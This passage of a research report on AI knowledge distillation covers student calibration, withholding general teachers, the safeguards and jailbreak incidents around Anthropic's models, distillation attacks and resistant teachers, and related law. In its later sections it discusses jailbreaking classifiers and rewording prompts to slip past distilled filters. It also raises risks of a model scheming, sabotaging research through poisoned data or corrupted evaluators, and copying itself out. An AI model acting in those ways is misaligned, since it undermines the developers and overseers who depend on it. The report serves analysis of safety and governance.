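Both models transcribed the long recordings in overlapping pieces, which is fast. Whisper's original method is slower but brought its error rate down to 10.4%, so the student matched Whisper only when Whisper used the faster, less accurate method. The short-recording average also covers mixed results. The student had a lower error rate than Whisper on one set of financial meetings (3.3% against 3.8%) but a noticeably higher one on sentences read from Wikipedia (6.3% against 4.2%).

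The frozen encoder and the varied training data both seem to have mattered. In shorter training runs, halving the encoder raised the error rate on unfamiliar speech from 7.4% to 10.5%, and training on only 2% of the data raised it to 13.8%. Even the better student in these runs showed some of the usual pattern, slightly beating Whisper on familiar speech (12.6% error against 12.8%) but trailing it on unfamiliar speech (7.4% against 5.3%).

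A newer version of Distil-Whisper, trained on 98,000 hours of audio according to Hugging Face's *Distil-Whisper* page, is about as accurate as its teacher, Whisper Large v3. In March 2026 figures from *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), the student had an error rate of 7.21% on short English recordings, compared with 7.44% for the teacher and 5.42% for the best system. On long recordings, the student was slightly worse than the teacher, at 11.7% against 11.2%. Most of the short test sets come from collections that the original Distil-Whisper was trained on, so these scores are weaker evidence about unfamiliar speech than the 2023 tests were.

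Distil-Whisper transcribes only English, while its teacher, Whisper, handles 99 languages. It kept most of Whisper's robustness in English by training on many speakers and recording conditions. A headline classifier could likewise train on many publishers, periods and writing styles without learning unrelated subjects such as chemistry.

Even varied speech data leaves out recordings without speech. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found that Whisper Large v3 wrote words for 62% of 42 clips of room noise and 97% of 600 clips of music. When developers filter out such mistakes before training, the student gets no examples where the correct output is empty. Zolkepli argues that the student therefore inherits the problem, but did not test Distil-Whisper. Gandhi and colleagues found that their student added fewer unspoken words than Whisper on long recordings, but those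 recordings contained speech.

Ordinary test collections can hide this failure because their makers trim the audio to the parts where someone is talking. Zolkepli found hallucinations or runaway repetition in 0.41% of clips from one such collection of podcasts and online videos, compared with 54.7% in a collection of YouTube clips not trimmed to speech.

### Limits that the student does not detect

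A narrow student is reliable only on a limited range of inputs, and ordinary distillation doesn't train it to detect inputs outside that range. The headline classifier will assign one of its 35 labels to a recipe, a legal contract or a headline in Finnish. One of those labels is "other", but the classifier learned it from headlines. Its confidence might drop on strange inputs, but the label alone doesn't show whether it had a sound basis. A free-text model might at least give an odd answer that a person would notice.

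This matters most when a student is used for safety. People who want to get a harmful request past a distilled filter will look for wording unlike its training data, so the filter's error rate on ordinary prompts may be a poor predictor of how it performs on theirs. Errors can also spread in a system of specialist models like Drexler's, where one model's mistaken output becomes an unfamiliar input for the next.

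Some methods that make a student safer may also further limit how well it handles unfamiliar inputs. Drexler wanted to control everything a specialist learns, and heavy pruning removes much of a general model's knowledge. Both could leave a student with less knowledge to draw on.

Operators can check inputs before they reach the student. Software can reject text in the wrong language or from an unapproved source, and a small model trained on permitted text, like the guide that Emde and colleagues used for outputs, could flag unusual inputs. These checks would probably miss the sentence about the doctor and the actor because it looks ordinary. To find that kind of failure, developers have to guess which shortcut the student might have learned, write test cases where that shortcut gives the wrong answer, and run them on the teacher too to see whether it has the same weakness.

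## Whether a student knows when it is likely to be wrong

A student's mistakes on unfamiliar inputs do less harm if its confidence drops when it makes them, because software can then send those cases to a person or a larger model. This works only if the student is reasonably well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. A classifier's confidence is usually the probability it gives to its chosen label. A model that writes text can state its confidence in words, or researchers can sample several answers and see how often they agree.

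### Measuring calibration

Suppose a student sorts ten headlines into two classes, reports 90% confidence each time, and gets seven right. The most common measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence in each group:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in group m and N is the total. All ten headlines fall into one group, so the ECE is |0.7 − 0.9|, or 0.2.

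A student can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help anyone find its mistakes. If the student had reported 70% for all ten headlines, its ECE would be zero, but its three mistakes would have the same confidence as its correct answers. Two other measures also improve when a model is more confident on the predictions it gets right. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the student gave to the correct class. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the student's probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others), then averages over the predictions. Lower is better for all three measures.

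| Confidence on all ten headlines | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.61 | 0.42 |

Most of the NLL at 90% comes from the three mistakes, which contribute 2.30 each, while each correct answer contributes only 0.11.

### Why accuracy can transfer without calibration

A label alone doesn't show how uncertain the teacher was. Suppose the teacher gives "acquisition" 60% and "partnership" 40% on a certain kind of borderline headline. If it always outputs its most probable label, the student is trained only on "acquisition" for these headlines and learns to assign it a probability near 100%. Picking the label at random according to the teacher's probabilities would preserve the uncertainty on average, but the student would need many similar headlines to learn the 60/40 split.

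A weaker student also needs to be less confident than its teacher. If a well-calibrated teacher reports 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time, a student that copies this confidence but is right only 85% of the time is overconfident.

Calibration holds only for a particular set of inputs. A student can match its teacher's probabilities on last year's headlines and still be badly overconfident on next year's, which it wasn't trained on.

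Soft targets solve the first of these problems, because the student then learns from the borderline headline to be unsure. But it learns a teacher's overconfidence from them just as easily.

### Evidence on soft targets

An overconfident teacher can produce an overconfident student. Brown and Russell (2026) found this in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, using algebra problems with five answer options. Their 7-billion-parameter teacher averaged 74.5% confidence but was right only 44.7% of the time. An 86-million-parameter student trained on its soft targets averaged 48% confidence and was right 26.6% of the time.

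They then trained a probe to predict the correct answer from the teacher's internal state. The probe was much better calibrated, with 52% confidence and 50.3% accuracy. A student trained on the probe's probabilities had 35.5% confidence and 29.4% accuracy, so the gap between confidence and accuracy fell from about 21 points to 6. Both students were only slightly better than guessing, so this result shows more about calibration than about building a useful student. The method also requires access to the teacher's internals. *Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) similarly argues that a student should learn from a calibrated teacher's uncertainty and give less weight to misleading peaks in the teacher's probabilities.

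A teacher's calibration also seems to affect its students' accuracy, which is separate from their calibration. In *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) distilled 17 image classifiers into each of two small networks. The teachers' calibration error accounted for 92% and 90% of the variation in the two students' accuracy (R²), while the teachers' accuracy accounted for only 68% and 56%. The researchers suggest that an overconfident teacher's soft targets are little better than bare labels. When they softened the teachers' probabilities with a temperature, the students' accuracy rose by 0.13 to 0.99 percentage points in six teacher-student pairs of similar networks.

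*Beyond Dark Knowledge* (Medina, Honeine and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration in both teachers and students. It used mixup, which blends two training images and their labels, for instance 70% cat and 30% dog. The student, a network with fewer than 3 million parameters, learned to match its teacher's soft targets on these blends, although the teacher had never trained on them. The table shows each teacher's ECE followed by its student's, on three sets of images.

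| Teacher | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Large | 0.007 → 0.005 | 0.005 → 0.020 | 0.050 → 0.046 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.009 → 0.009 | 0.017 → 0.032 | 0.063 → 0.042 |
| ResNet152V2 | 0.015 → 0.013 | 0.062 → 0.050 | 0.080 → 0.038 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.010 → 0.007 | 0.029 → 0.036 | 0.152 → 0.194 |

The student was better calibrated than its teacher in seven of the twelve cases. On ImageNet, the worst-calibrated teacher had a student that was even worse calibrated, although more accurate. Students also tended to be overconfident when their teachers were overconfident, and underconfident when their teachers were underconfident. On CIFAR-100, for example, ConvNeXt-Tiny and its student were both underconfident.

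Mixup accounts for only part of the improvement in calibration. On CIFAR-100, students distilled without it had an ECE of 0.031 to 0.061, and adding mixup lowered the ECE for three of the four teachers. A student trained on the same dataset without a teacher had an average confidence of 95% but an accuracy of 81%. Some of the paper's ECE figures for students without teachers can't be right. The ImageNet figure is 0.127, but ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which was 0.159 for that student.

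### Students that reason before answering

Ghita and colleagues found that more data can improve a student's labels while making its probabilities worse. As they gave the half-size, adapter-trained headline students more of the teacher's reasoning, accuracy leveled off at about 82%, while NLL and the Brier score improved and then got worse. Since accuracy held steady, the students were probably becoming too confident in their wrong labels.

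The researchers suggest that long reasoning competes with the label for the adapter's limited capacity. The adapter may also give the label a probability near 1 once its reasoning has settled on a category, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Adapters trained on bare labels had the best NLL and Brier scores, so training on labels alone doesn't always produce the worst probabilities.

The students trained on soft targets did not give very good probabilities either. One with 16% of the teacher's parameters chose the right label 88% of the time but had a Brier score of 0.31. A classifier that made the same choices and reported 88% confidence every time would have scored better, at about 0.22. This comparison is rough because the study seems to have obtained labels and probabilities in different ways. Another student in the study had a similar Brier score even though only 7% of its labels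 were correct.

On-policy distillation, in which the student trains on its own answers, can make the student sound too certain. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied a version where the teacher is a copy of the student that also sees extra material, such as the correct solution. The student learns to sound as certain as the teacher without seeing that material. On science questions, the average stated confidence of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 89.7% to 97.2%.

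Accuracy rose from 31.0% to 49.1%, faster than confidence, so the gap between them shrank from 58.7 to 48.1 points. The researchers nevertheless describe the rise in confidence as worsening overconfidence. The damage was clearer on a test of using software tools, where the model reported nearly 100% confidence on everything after training. A correct answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one in 39.6% of pairs before training, but in only 8.5% afterwards. A second model improved on the same measure, from 35.1% to 50.3%. The same mismatch could arise whenever a developer gives the teacher documents or instructions that the deployed student won't have.

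Even with an ordinary, larger teacher, on-policy distillation does little to correct confident mistakes. Cao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation*, show that the usual correction to the logit of a token the student has written has size

|log p_T − log p_S| · (1 − p_S)

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for that token. If the student gives a token 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.25, the correction is about 0.35. If the student gives it 0.99 and the teacher 0.5, the disagreement is larger in absolute terms, but the correction is only 0.007. In their main experiment, the student gave more than 0.9 to about 72% of its tokens, and these supplied only 2.4% of the total training signal.

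Cao and colleagues replaced the correction with the absolute difference, |p_S − p_T|, which is 0.49 in the second case. The change raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's average score on five mathematics tests from 44.4% to 51.8%. They also found a lower ECE on one of the tests, using agreement among eight sampled answers as the measure of confidence.

### Training a model to report its own reliability

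Some methods teach confidence separately from answers. Zhang and colleagues had the student attempt each question several times, then trained it to state the proportion of correct attempts as its confidence, while still learning its answers from the teacher. For the Qwen model, this cut ECE from 0.486 to 0.266 on science questions and from 0.321 to 0.228 on tool use, with slightly higher accuracy. Eight attempts per question were enough, but the standard version needs an automatic way to check the answers.

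In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a probe to estimate how likely a reasoning model was to be right, based on its internal state just before it answered. On factual questions, the probe's expected calibration error (ECE) was 5 to 38 times lower than that of the model's stated confidence. They then wrote the probe's estimates into answers sampled from the model and fine-tuned the model on those answers. After fine-tuning, the ECE of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 0.542 to 0.113 on question sets unlike its training data.

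Both methods base the target on how well the deployed model itself performs, so a weak student learns to report lower confidence than a strong teacher would. Their results on unfamiliar material are less consistent. When Zhang and colleagues trained on tool use and tested on chemistry, their method reduced ECE from 0.599 to 0.358, which is still high. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained small predictors to estimate, before a model starts on a problem, how confident it will be afterwards, but the improvement in calibration did not consistently carry over to other kinds of reasoning.

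Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, uses the large model as the standard instead. For each input, the small model produces a set of probability distributions built to contain the large model's distribution with a chosen probability. Because a small model can't make reliable decisions on every input, the thesis extends the method to pass some inputs to the large model. This can make the combined system about as reliable as the large model, but it doesn't catch mistakes that both models make.

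### Errors that get past a confidence threshold

Suppose a company has a student label 10,000 headlines and sends those labeled with less than 90% confidence to a person, who corrects every wrong label among them. The table compares two students that choose the same labels but report different confidence levels.

| Headlines | Actual accuracy | Errors | Calibrated student's confidence | Overconfident student's confidence |
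|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 98% | 120 | 98% | 99% |
| 2,000 | 90% | 200 | 90% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 250 | 75% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 450 | 55% | 75% |

With the calibrated student, the person reviews 2,000 headlines, and 320 errors get through. With the overconfident student, the person reviews only 1,000 headlines, and 570 errors get through. The company might not notice the extra errors, because the overconfident student's reported confidence implies only 200 errors among the headlines it kept. The overconfident student would also look cheaper to run.

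This student is easy to fix because it is still more confident on the headlines it is more likely to label correctly. Raising the threshold to 95% would send the third group to the person as well and bring the errors back down to 320. Developers can also divide the student's logits by a temperature after training, which changes its confidence but not its choice of label. Both fixes require a sample with trustworthy labels, not just the teacher's.

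No threshold helps much when a student reports nearly the same confidence for everything, as the Qwen model did on tool use. A threshold chosen on familiar inputs may also fail on new ones. Xi and colleagues say that rescaling a reasoning model's stated confidence after training rarely transfers.

### Student agents

An agent can make many decisions before anyone sees a result, so its confidence in a single step may be a poor guide to whether the whole task will succeed. Suppose an agent is 95% confident at each of 20 steps and is right 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets all 20 steps right in about 36% of runs. If the errors all fall in the same few runs, it could get all 20 right in up to 95% of runs. Its confidence in each step is equally well calibrated in both cases.

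Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a simple baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps. A warning is also of little use if it comes after an agent has sent a payment or deleted a file. The paper adds that an agent should hand over a decision when the expected benefit of asking outweighs the drawbacks, which isn't always when the agent is least certain. For example, asking achieves nothing if the person is no better at the task.

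Distillation adds another difficulty, which the survey calls the calibration-transfer gap. A method for estimating confidence might be accurate on the teacher's runs but not on the student's. The student's mistakes lead it into situations the teacher seldom encountered, and it is less able to recover from them. Samsung's household-chores student, for example, succeeded over 13 percentage points less often than its teacher did with the same kind of notes. If confidence estimates were right on average for the teacher and stayed the same for the student, they would be too high by that amount.

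On-policy distillation might narrow this gap because it trains the student in situations that its own actions produce, but Lin and colleagues found no test of this. They found work on related questions, such as passing on a teacher's confidence about upcoming tokens. But no paper in their collection, which has a core of 120 papers, measured whether confidence in completing a whole task was well calibrated on runs that a student had generated. Such a test would record the student's confidence at several points during complete tasks and compare it with how often the student succeeded.

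## Keeping the general teacher internal and releasing only students

Distillation could also change who gets to use a general model. A company could keep the model internal as a teacher and release only task-specific students. The teacher would label data, write training text and grade the students' answers, but nobody outside the company could send it a prompt or download its weights. A bank might buy a student that sorts headlines, and a hospital might buy one that codes medical records.

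This arrangement makes people safer only if four conditions hold. The public must have access only to the students. The students must lack the teacher's dangerous abilities. The company must be able to guard the teacher better internally than it could if it released the model. And narrow students must meet enough of the demand for AI that neither the company nor a competitor releases a general model anyway.

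### Support and objections

The main attraction of withholding the teacher is that outsiders can't jailbreak it or fine-tune away its refusals. The safeguards on a public model have to hold against everyone who tries to get past them. But the company would also have to keep the teacher out of any cascade, where it would receive outsiders' difficult cases, and so lose the accuracy that a cascade gains.

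The heavily pruned headline classifier is the best evidence that a useful student can lack much of its teacher's knowledge, although Ghita and colleagues did not confirm this with a relearning test. Some narrow tasks are also dangerous in themselves, so a student that did only one of them would still need guarding. For example, Anthropic tested its Claude models on predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This skill helps people design gene therapies, but it could also help them design dangerous viruses.

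A company can vet its employees, limit how many of them use the teacher and record what they do with it. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) judge that outsiders would probably find an internal model no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. But they point out that internal models often have access to training systems, security controls and the company's own code. Employees may use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safeguards. The teacher may therefore be better protected from outsiders but able to do more damage inside the company.

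Two sources suggest there could be demand for the students. Meta's *Distillation*, a guide for developers, says a well-trained student can match a large general model on a specialized task, and suggests aiming for scores within 5% of the teacher's. Belcak and colleagues expect small specialists to handle many of the calls that agents make. A withheld model might also build specialists without distilling itself. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model worked largely on its own for over a week on a genomics project. It assembled data on millions of cells from 138 animal species and trained a model to find cells that do the same job in distantly related animals. The trained model outperformed one 100 times larger that was recently published in *Science*.

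However, general models seem to have their greatest advantage on long, complicated jobs. Anthropic found that Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5, outperformed Anthropic's other models by a wider margin as tasks got longer and more complex. The payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to make a change throughout a 50-million-line program in a day, which would have taken a team over two months by hand. It isn't obvious how to divide such a job among narrow students. Anthropic's models also beat specialized protein models on the virus-shell task without being trained for it. Customers who want this kind of help will look for a general model, and a company that refuses to sell one may lose them to a competitor.

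### What developers have released

In April 2025, Meta released the students of a general teacher model but kept the teacher internal. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) introduced three models, each using only some of its parameters for any given token.

| Model | Role | Active parameters | Total parameters | Available to download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behemoth | Teacher | 288 billion | Nearly 2 trillion | No |
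| Maverick | Student | 17 billion | 400 billion | Yes |
| Scout | Student | 17 billion | 109 billion | Yes |

Meta used what it calls codistillation, in which the student learns from the teacher during pretraining. The loss combined Behemoth's soft targets with the correct tokens and changed the balance between them during training. Running a model as large as Behemoth over trillions of tokens takes a lot of compute, so Meta got most of the targets from Behemoth's own pretraining and ran Behemoth separately only on new data added for the student.

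Meta said it withheld Behemoth because the model was still training; safety was not the reason. Lockwood writes in *Llama 4*, a page of personal notes, that Meta later abandoned the model because it performed poorly. Both students were broad models. Meta describes them as "general purpose" and recommends Maverick for chat, writing and understanding images. Anyone who downloaded the students could fine-tune them for other tasks.

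Other laboratories also release general students. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Google's Gemini Nano and Meta's Muse Glimmer are examples. The headline classifier is much narrower, but its teacher, Qwen3-32B, is open, so NVIDIA had no private teacher to withhold.

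Companies have kept their strongest models to themselves for a while. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it, as Delaney and colleagues describe. Anthropic was using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally by February 24, 2026, and announced the model on April 7. It gave access only to a small group of cybersecurity partners because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws without help. In June, it launched a model of the same class for everyone, with new safeguards. In October 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic published mathematical results from models they had not released.

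These cases show that a company can run a valuable general model without selling access to it. But both companies kept selling other general models throughout, so the cases don't show that a company can support itself by selling only narrow students.

### One model under two sets of rules

In 2026, Anthropic released a general model and restricted what most people could do with it, which is nearly the opposite of withholding the teacher. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on November 9, describes the two as "the same underlying model", so neither is a student of the other. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

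At the launch of the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the safeguards were separate classifiers that detect requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to distil the model. An older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead, and the software notifies the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and it reverses the usual cascade. Cybersecurity partners got Mythos 5, which lacks the safeguards for their field. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version that kept the cybersecurity safeguards but not the biology and chemistry ones. The company could therefore serve each group differently without training a student for any of them.

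These classifiers restrict what users can get from the model, but its abilities remain in its weights, so a user whose request gets past them can use the general model's full ability. In Anthropic's testing, a public contest with more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak (one method that works on almost any request). An outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, even when the partner added any of 30 known jailbreak techniques. But the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test.

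A jailbreak technique then led the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to both models. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that they were back by July 1, with a new classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". A teacher kept internal would not have been exposed to this attack. A narrow student might have been, but jailbreaking it would have unlocked fewer capabilities.

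The classifiers also stop harmless work. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that this was stricter than it wanted. Withholding the teacher stops even more harmless work, because outsiders lose its help with everything that no student can do. Anthropic's protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. If Anthropic had released only students, outside researchers would have had to wait for a student that could do the same work.

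| Arrangement | Who can prompt the general model | What outsiders get | Main protection against misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld teacher, narrow students | Employees | Task-specific models | Abilities the students lack |
| Llama 4 in 2025 | Employees, for Behemoth | Weights of general students | Refusals and optional filters |
| Fable and Mythos | Everyone, with approved groups facing fewer restrictions | Use of a general model, without its weights | Classifiers and vetting |

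### Risks that stay inside the company

Withholding a teacher from the public does not prevent harm that starts inside the company. Delaney and colleagues consider harm from a model that misbehaves on its own and from an employee who misuses or steals it. They ask whether each has the means, motive and opportunity. The outcomes they fear most are sabotage of AI research, a catastrophic attack carried out with the model's help, and theft of the model's weights.

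A teacher has an unusually good opportunity for sabotage because its outputs become other models' training data. Delaney and colleagues mention poisoned synthetic data and corrupted AI evaluators, and developers use teachers both to write data and to grade students. Since students can pick up the teacher's hidden traits and ordinary mistakes, 100 students of one teacher may all have the same flaw. A customer who finds the flaw can't test the internal teacher to trace its source.

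Outsiders would also have less chance to find faults in the teacher itself. A public launch brings independent testers, auditors and many users, while a model that is never launched may get none of them. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, as quoted by Delaney and colleagues, said that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers should publish specific details of their internal models, for instance in the documents that accompany a release, and give regulators more in confidence.

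The arrangement also leaves the company as the only user of the general model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, argues that companies already have reasons to release less. A model that can do the work of AI researchers may be worth more to its developer as a researcher than as a product. Each advance then helps with the next, and the leading company pulls further ahead. Stix and colleagues fear that a company could gather enough power this way to threaten democratic institutions before anyone outside noticed.

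Delaney and colleagues add that a company may hold back a model that speeds up research to avoid helping its competitors. Outsiders would find it hard to tell that decision from one made for safety, since both leave the public with weaker models. As the gap between the internal and public models widens, the internal model becomes more valuable to a thief, who could fine-tune the stolen weights to remove the safeguards and automate their own research.

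Companies that sell their general models also face most of these internal risks, but usually only for the weeks or months before a launch. Keeping the teacher internal extends that period indefinitely, and there is no launch to prompt outside testing. Withholding the teacher could still be the better choice if misuse by the public is the larger danger. Whether it is depends on how well the company governs itself, which outsiders can't easily check.

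Stix and colleagues recommend that a company test a model for scheming (secretly pursuing goals its developers don't share) before using it internally, and set rules for who may use it and for what. One internal body would supervise those decisions and another would monitor daily use. The company would also share information about the model with government agencies and plan with them for emergencies. Delaney and colleagues want a new risk report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. They would send the part about insider threats only to regulators, because a published account of the defenses would help a dishonest employee.

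Stix and colleagues worry much less about small specialized systems, even inside a company, with a few exceptions such as models that monitor other models. A student that monitors its teacher for misbehavior would be one of those exceptions.

### Copying a model from outside

Customers of a general model can copy some of its abilities without having its weights, by training their own models on its answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic said this broke its terms of service and regional restrictions.

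The same post calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, so Anthropic was objecting to its use without permission. Fortune (2026) covered the dispute as partly a question of where standard industry practice begins.

Anthropic also objects on safety grounds, because a copy could spread nearly the same abilities without the safeguards. This is plausible because students often lose their teacher's refusals even when nobody intends it. The Fable 5 classifiers therefore look for distillation attempts, and when they detect one, the copier gets the weaker model's answers to train on. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests.

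Outsiders can't distil the teacher directly if they can't query it. They can still distil its students, and they gain more from broader ones. A headline classifier's labels let them train little more than another headline classifier, but copying a general assistant gives them some of the general ability that the company meant to keep internal.

A developer that does sell access might instead make its model a bad teacher. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, fine-tuned models with reinforcement learning to maximize

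J = E[R − β · D(new ‖ original) + η · D(new ‖ proxy)]

R rewards good answers, E is the average over the model's responses, and D is the KL divergence. The first divergence keeps the new model close to the original, and the second measures its distance from a small proxy for a likely student. With η = 1, training rewards good answers to which the small model assigns low probability. With η = −1, training rewards staying close to the small model, which makes the new model easier to learn from.

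The researchers paired a 12-billion-parameter Gemma teacher with a 4-billion-parameter student, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen teacher with a 1.7-billion-parameter student. The table shows accuracy on mathematics problems and on multiple-choice questions about common sense. The ordinary students learned through on-policy distillation with reverse KL.

| Model | Gemma, mathematics | Gemma, common sense | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, common sense |
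|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original teacher | 63.9% | 78.6% | 62.5% | 83.7% |
| Resistant teacher | 64.9% | 79.1% | 65.1% | 83.9% |
| Student before distillation | 41.3% | 68.9% | 52.6% | 74.4% |
| Ordinary student | 49.5% | 70.5% | 50.2% | 74.0% |
| Student of resistant teacher | 16.5% | 27.6% | 21.5% | 26.3% |

The resistant teachers did slightly better than the original teachers, but their students ended up far worse than before distillation. Some of these students reached the right answer, began an unnecessary check and then switched to a wrong one. When the teachers continued from the same partial answers, they stayed correct 89% to 95% of the time. Other students got stuck repeating a few words. With η = −1, the Qwen student reached 61.5% in mathematics, so the same method can also improve a company's own students.

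The effect extended to other subjects. When Zhan and colleagues trained the resistance only on mathematics, the students' accuracy on common-sense questions fell below 10%. But this version may harm the teacher more than the main results suggest. Its Qwen teacher scored 48.2% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 65.5% for the original.

This defense might not have stopped the copying that Anthropic alleges. Zhan and colleagues trained their students on the teacher's probabilities, but a commercial service may return only text. A copier who trains on correct written answers might avoid much of the damage. The largest teacher they tested had only 12 billion parameters, and they leave larger models to future work. A company using this defense would also need to keep the original model to distill its own students, so it would still have an internal teacher to protect.

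### How the law treats teachers and students

New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, defined a frontier model partly by a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the act, which was briefly law in that form, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. The act described distillation as training a smaller model "with similar or equivalent capabilities". A headline classifier would probably have been exempt because it costs less to distill and can do far less than its teacher, but a general assistant that cost more than $5 million to distill might have been covered.

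Amendments signed in March 2026 removed the distillation clause, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The new definition closely follows California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. New York's amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets two conditions for a frontier model. It must be a foundation model, meaning one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Its training must also have used more than 10²⁶ operations. A headline classifier is not a foundation model, and most general students would fall below the training threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a student with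 30 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens would use about 5.4 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 5% of the threshold, however powerful its teacher was.

The total includes any fine-tuning or other material changes a developer makes to an earlier foundation model. The total for a general student made by pruning a frontier teacher might therefore include the teacher's original training, while the total for a student with separate starting weights would not. Two students with similar abilities could then fall on different sides of the threshold. Firms that only use or build on other companies' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Cooley advises firms that retrain or substantially modify a frontier model to check whether the act covers them.

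A withheld teacher would probably meet both conditions, but New York's act requires developers to publish a report on a model only when they "deploy" it, which means making it available to a third party. A developer that keeps the teacher internal therefore doesn't have to publish a report on it.

Other duties still apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights and catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those internal risks, normally every three months. SB 53 has the same requirements. New York exempts the assessments from its public records law, so officials would learn about a withheld teacher but the public might not. Delaney and colleagues note that neither state sets a minimum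 standard for the protections a company describes. New York's original act would have required an annual independent audit and prohibited deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments dropped both provisions.

The European Union's AI Act gives more weight to what a model can do. A model counts as general-purpose only if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat 10²³ operations of training and the ability to generate language, images or video as a sign of such a model. They make an exception for narrow models, such as one that only transcribes speech, even if its training took 10²⁴ operations. By this reasoning, the headline classifier and Distil-Whisper are narrow, while Maverick and Muse Glimmer are not. The speech example leaves unclear whether a student counts as narrow if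 its other abilities return after a little retraining.

The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the act, lets signatories do less testing on a model that is similarly safe to one they have already assessed, or safer. For example, they can test it without independent evaluators. A student of one of the most powerful models could qualify, but lower benchmark scores are not enough. It must also have no known difference in tendencies or safeguards that would make it riskier, so a student that has lost its teacher's refusals might not qualify.

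Delaney and colleagues find it less clear how European law treats withheld models, because the act doesn't specify whether its duties cover purely internal use. The Code does cover a signatory's own use of a model, and requires protection against insiders and against models that try to copy themselves out. Signatories must also tell the EU's AI Office how they have used a model to develop other models, which would include using it as a teacher. New York's public reports must give a model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, but can omit its use in developing other models and the teacher it learned from.
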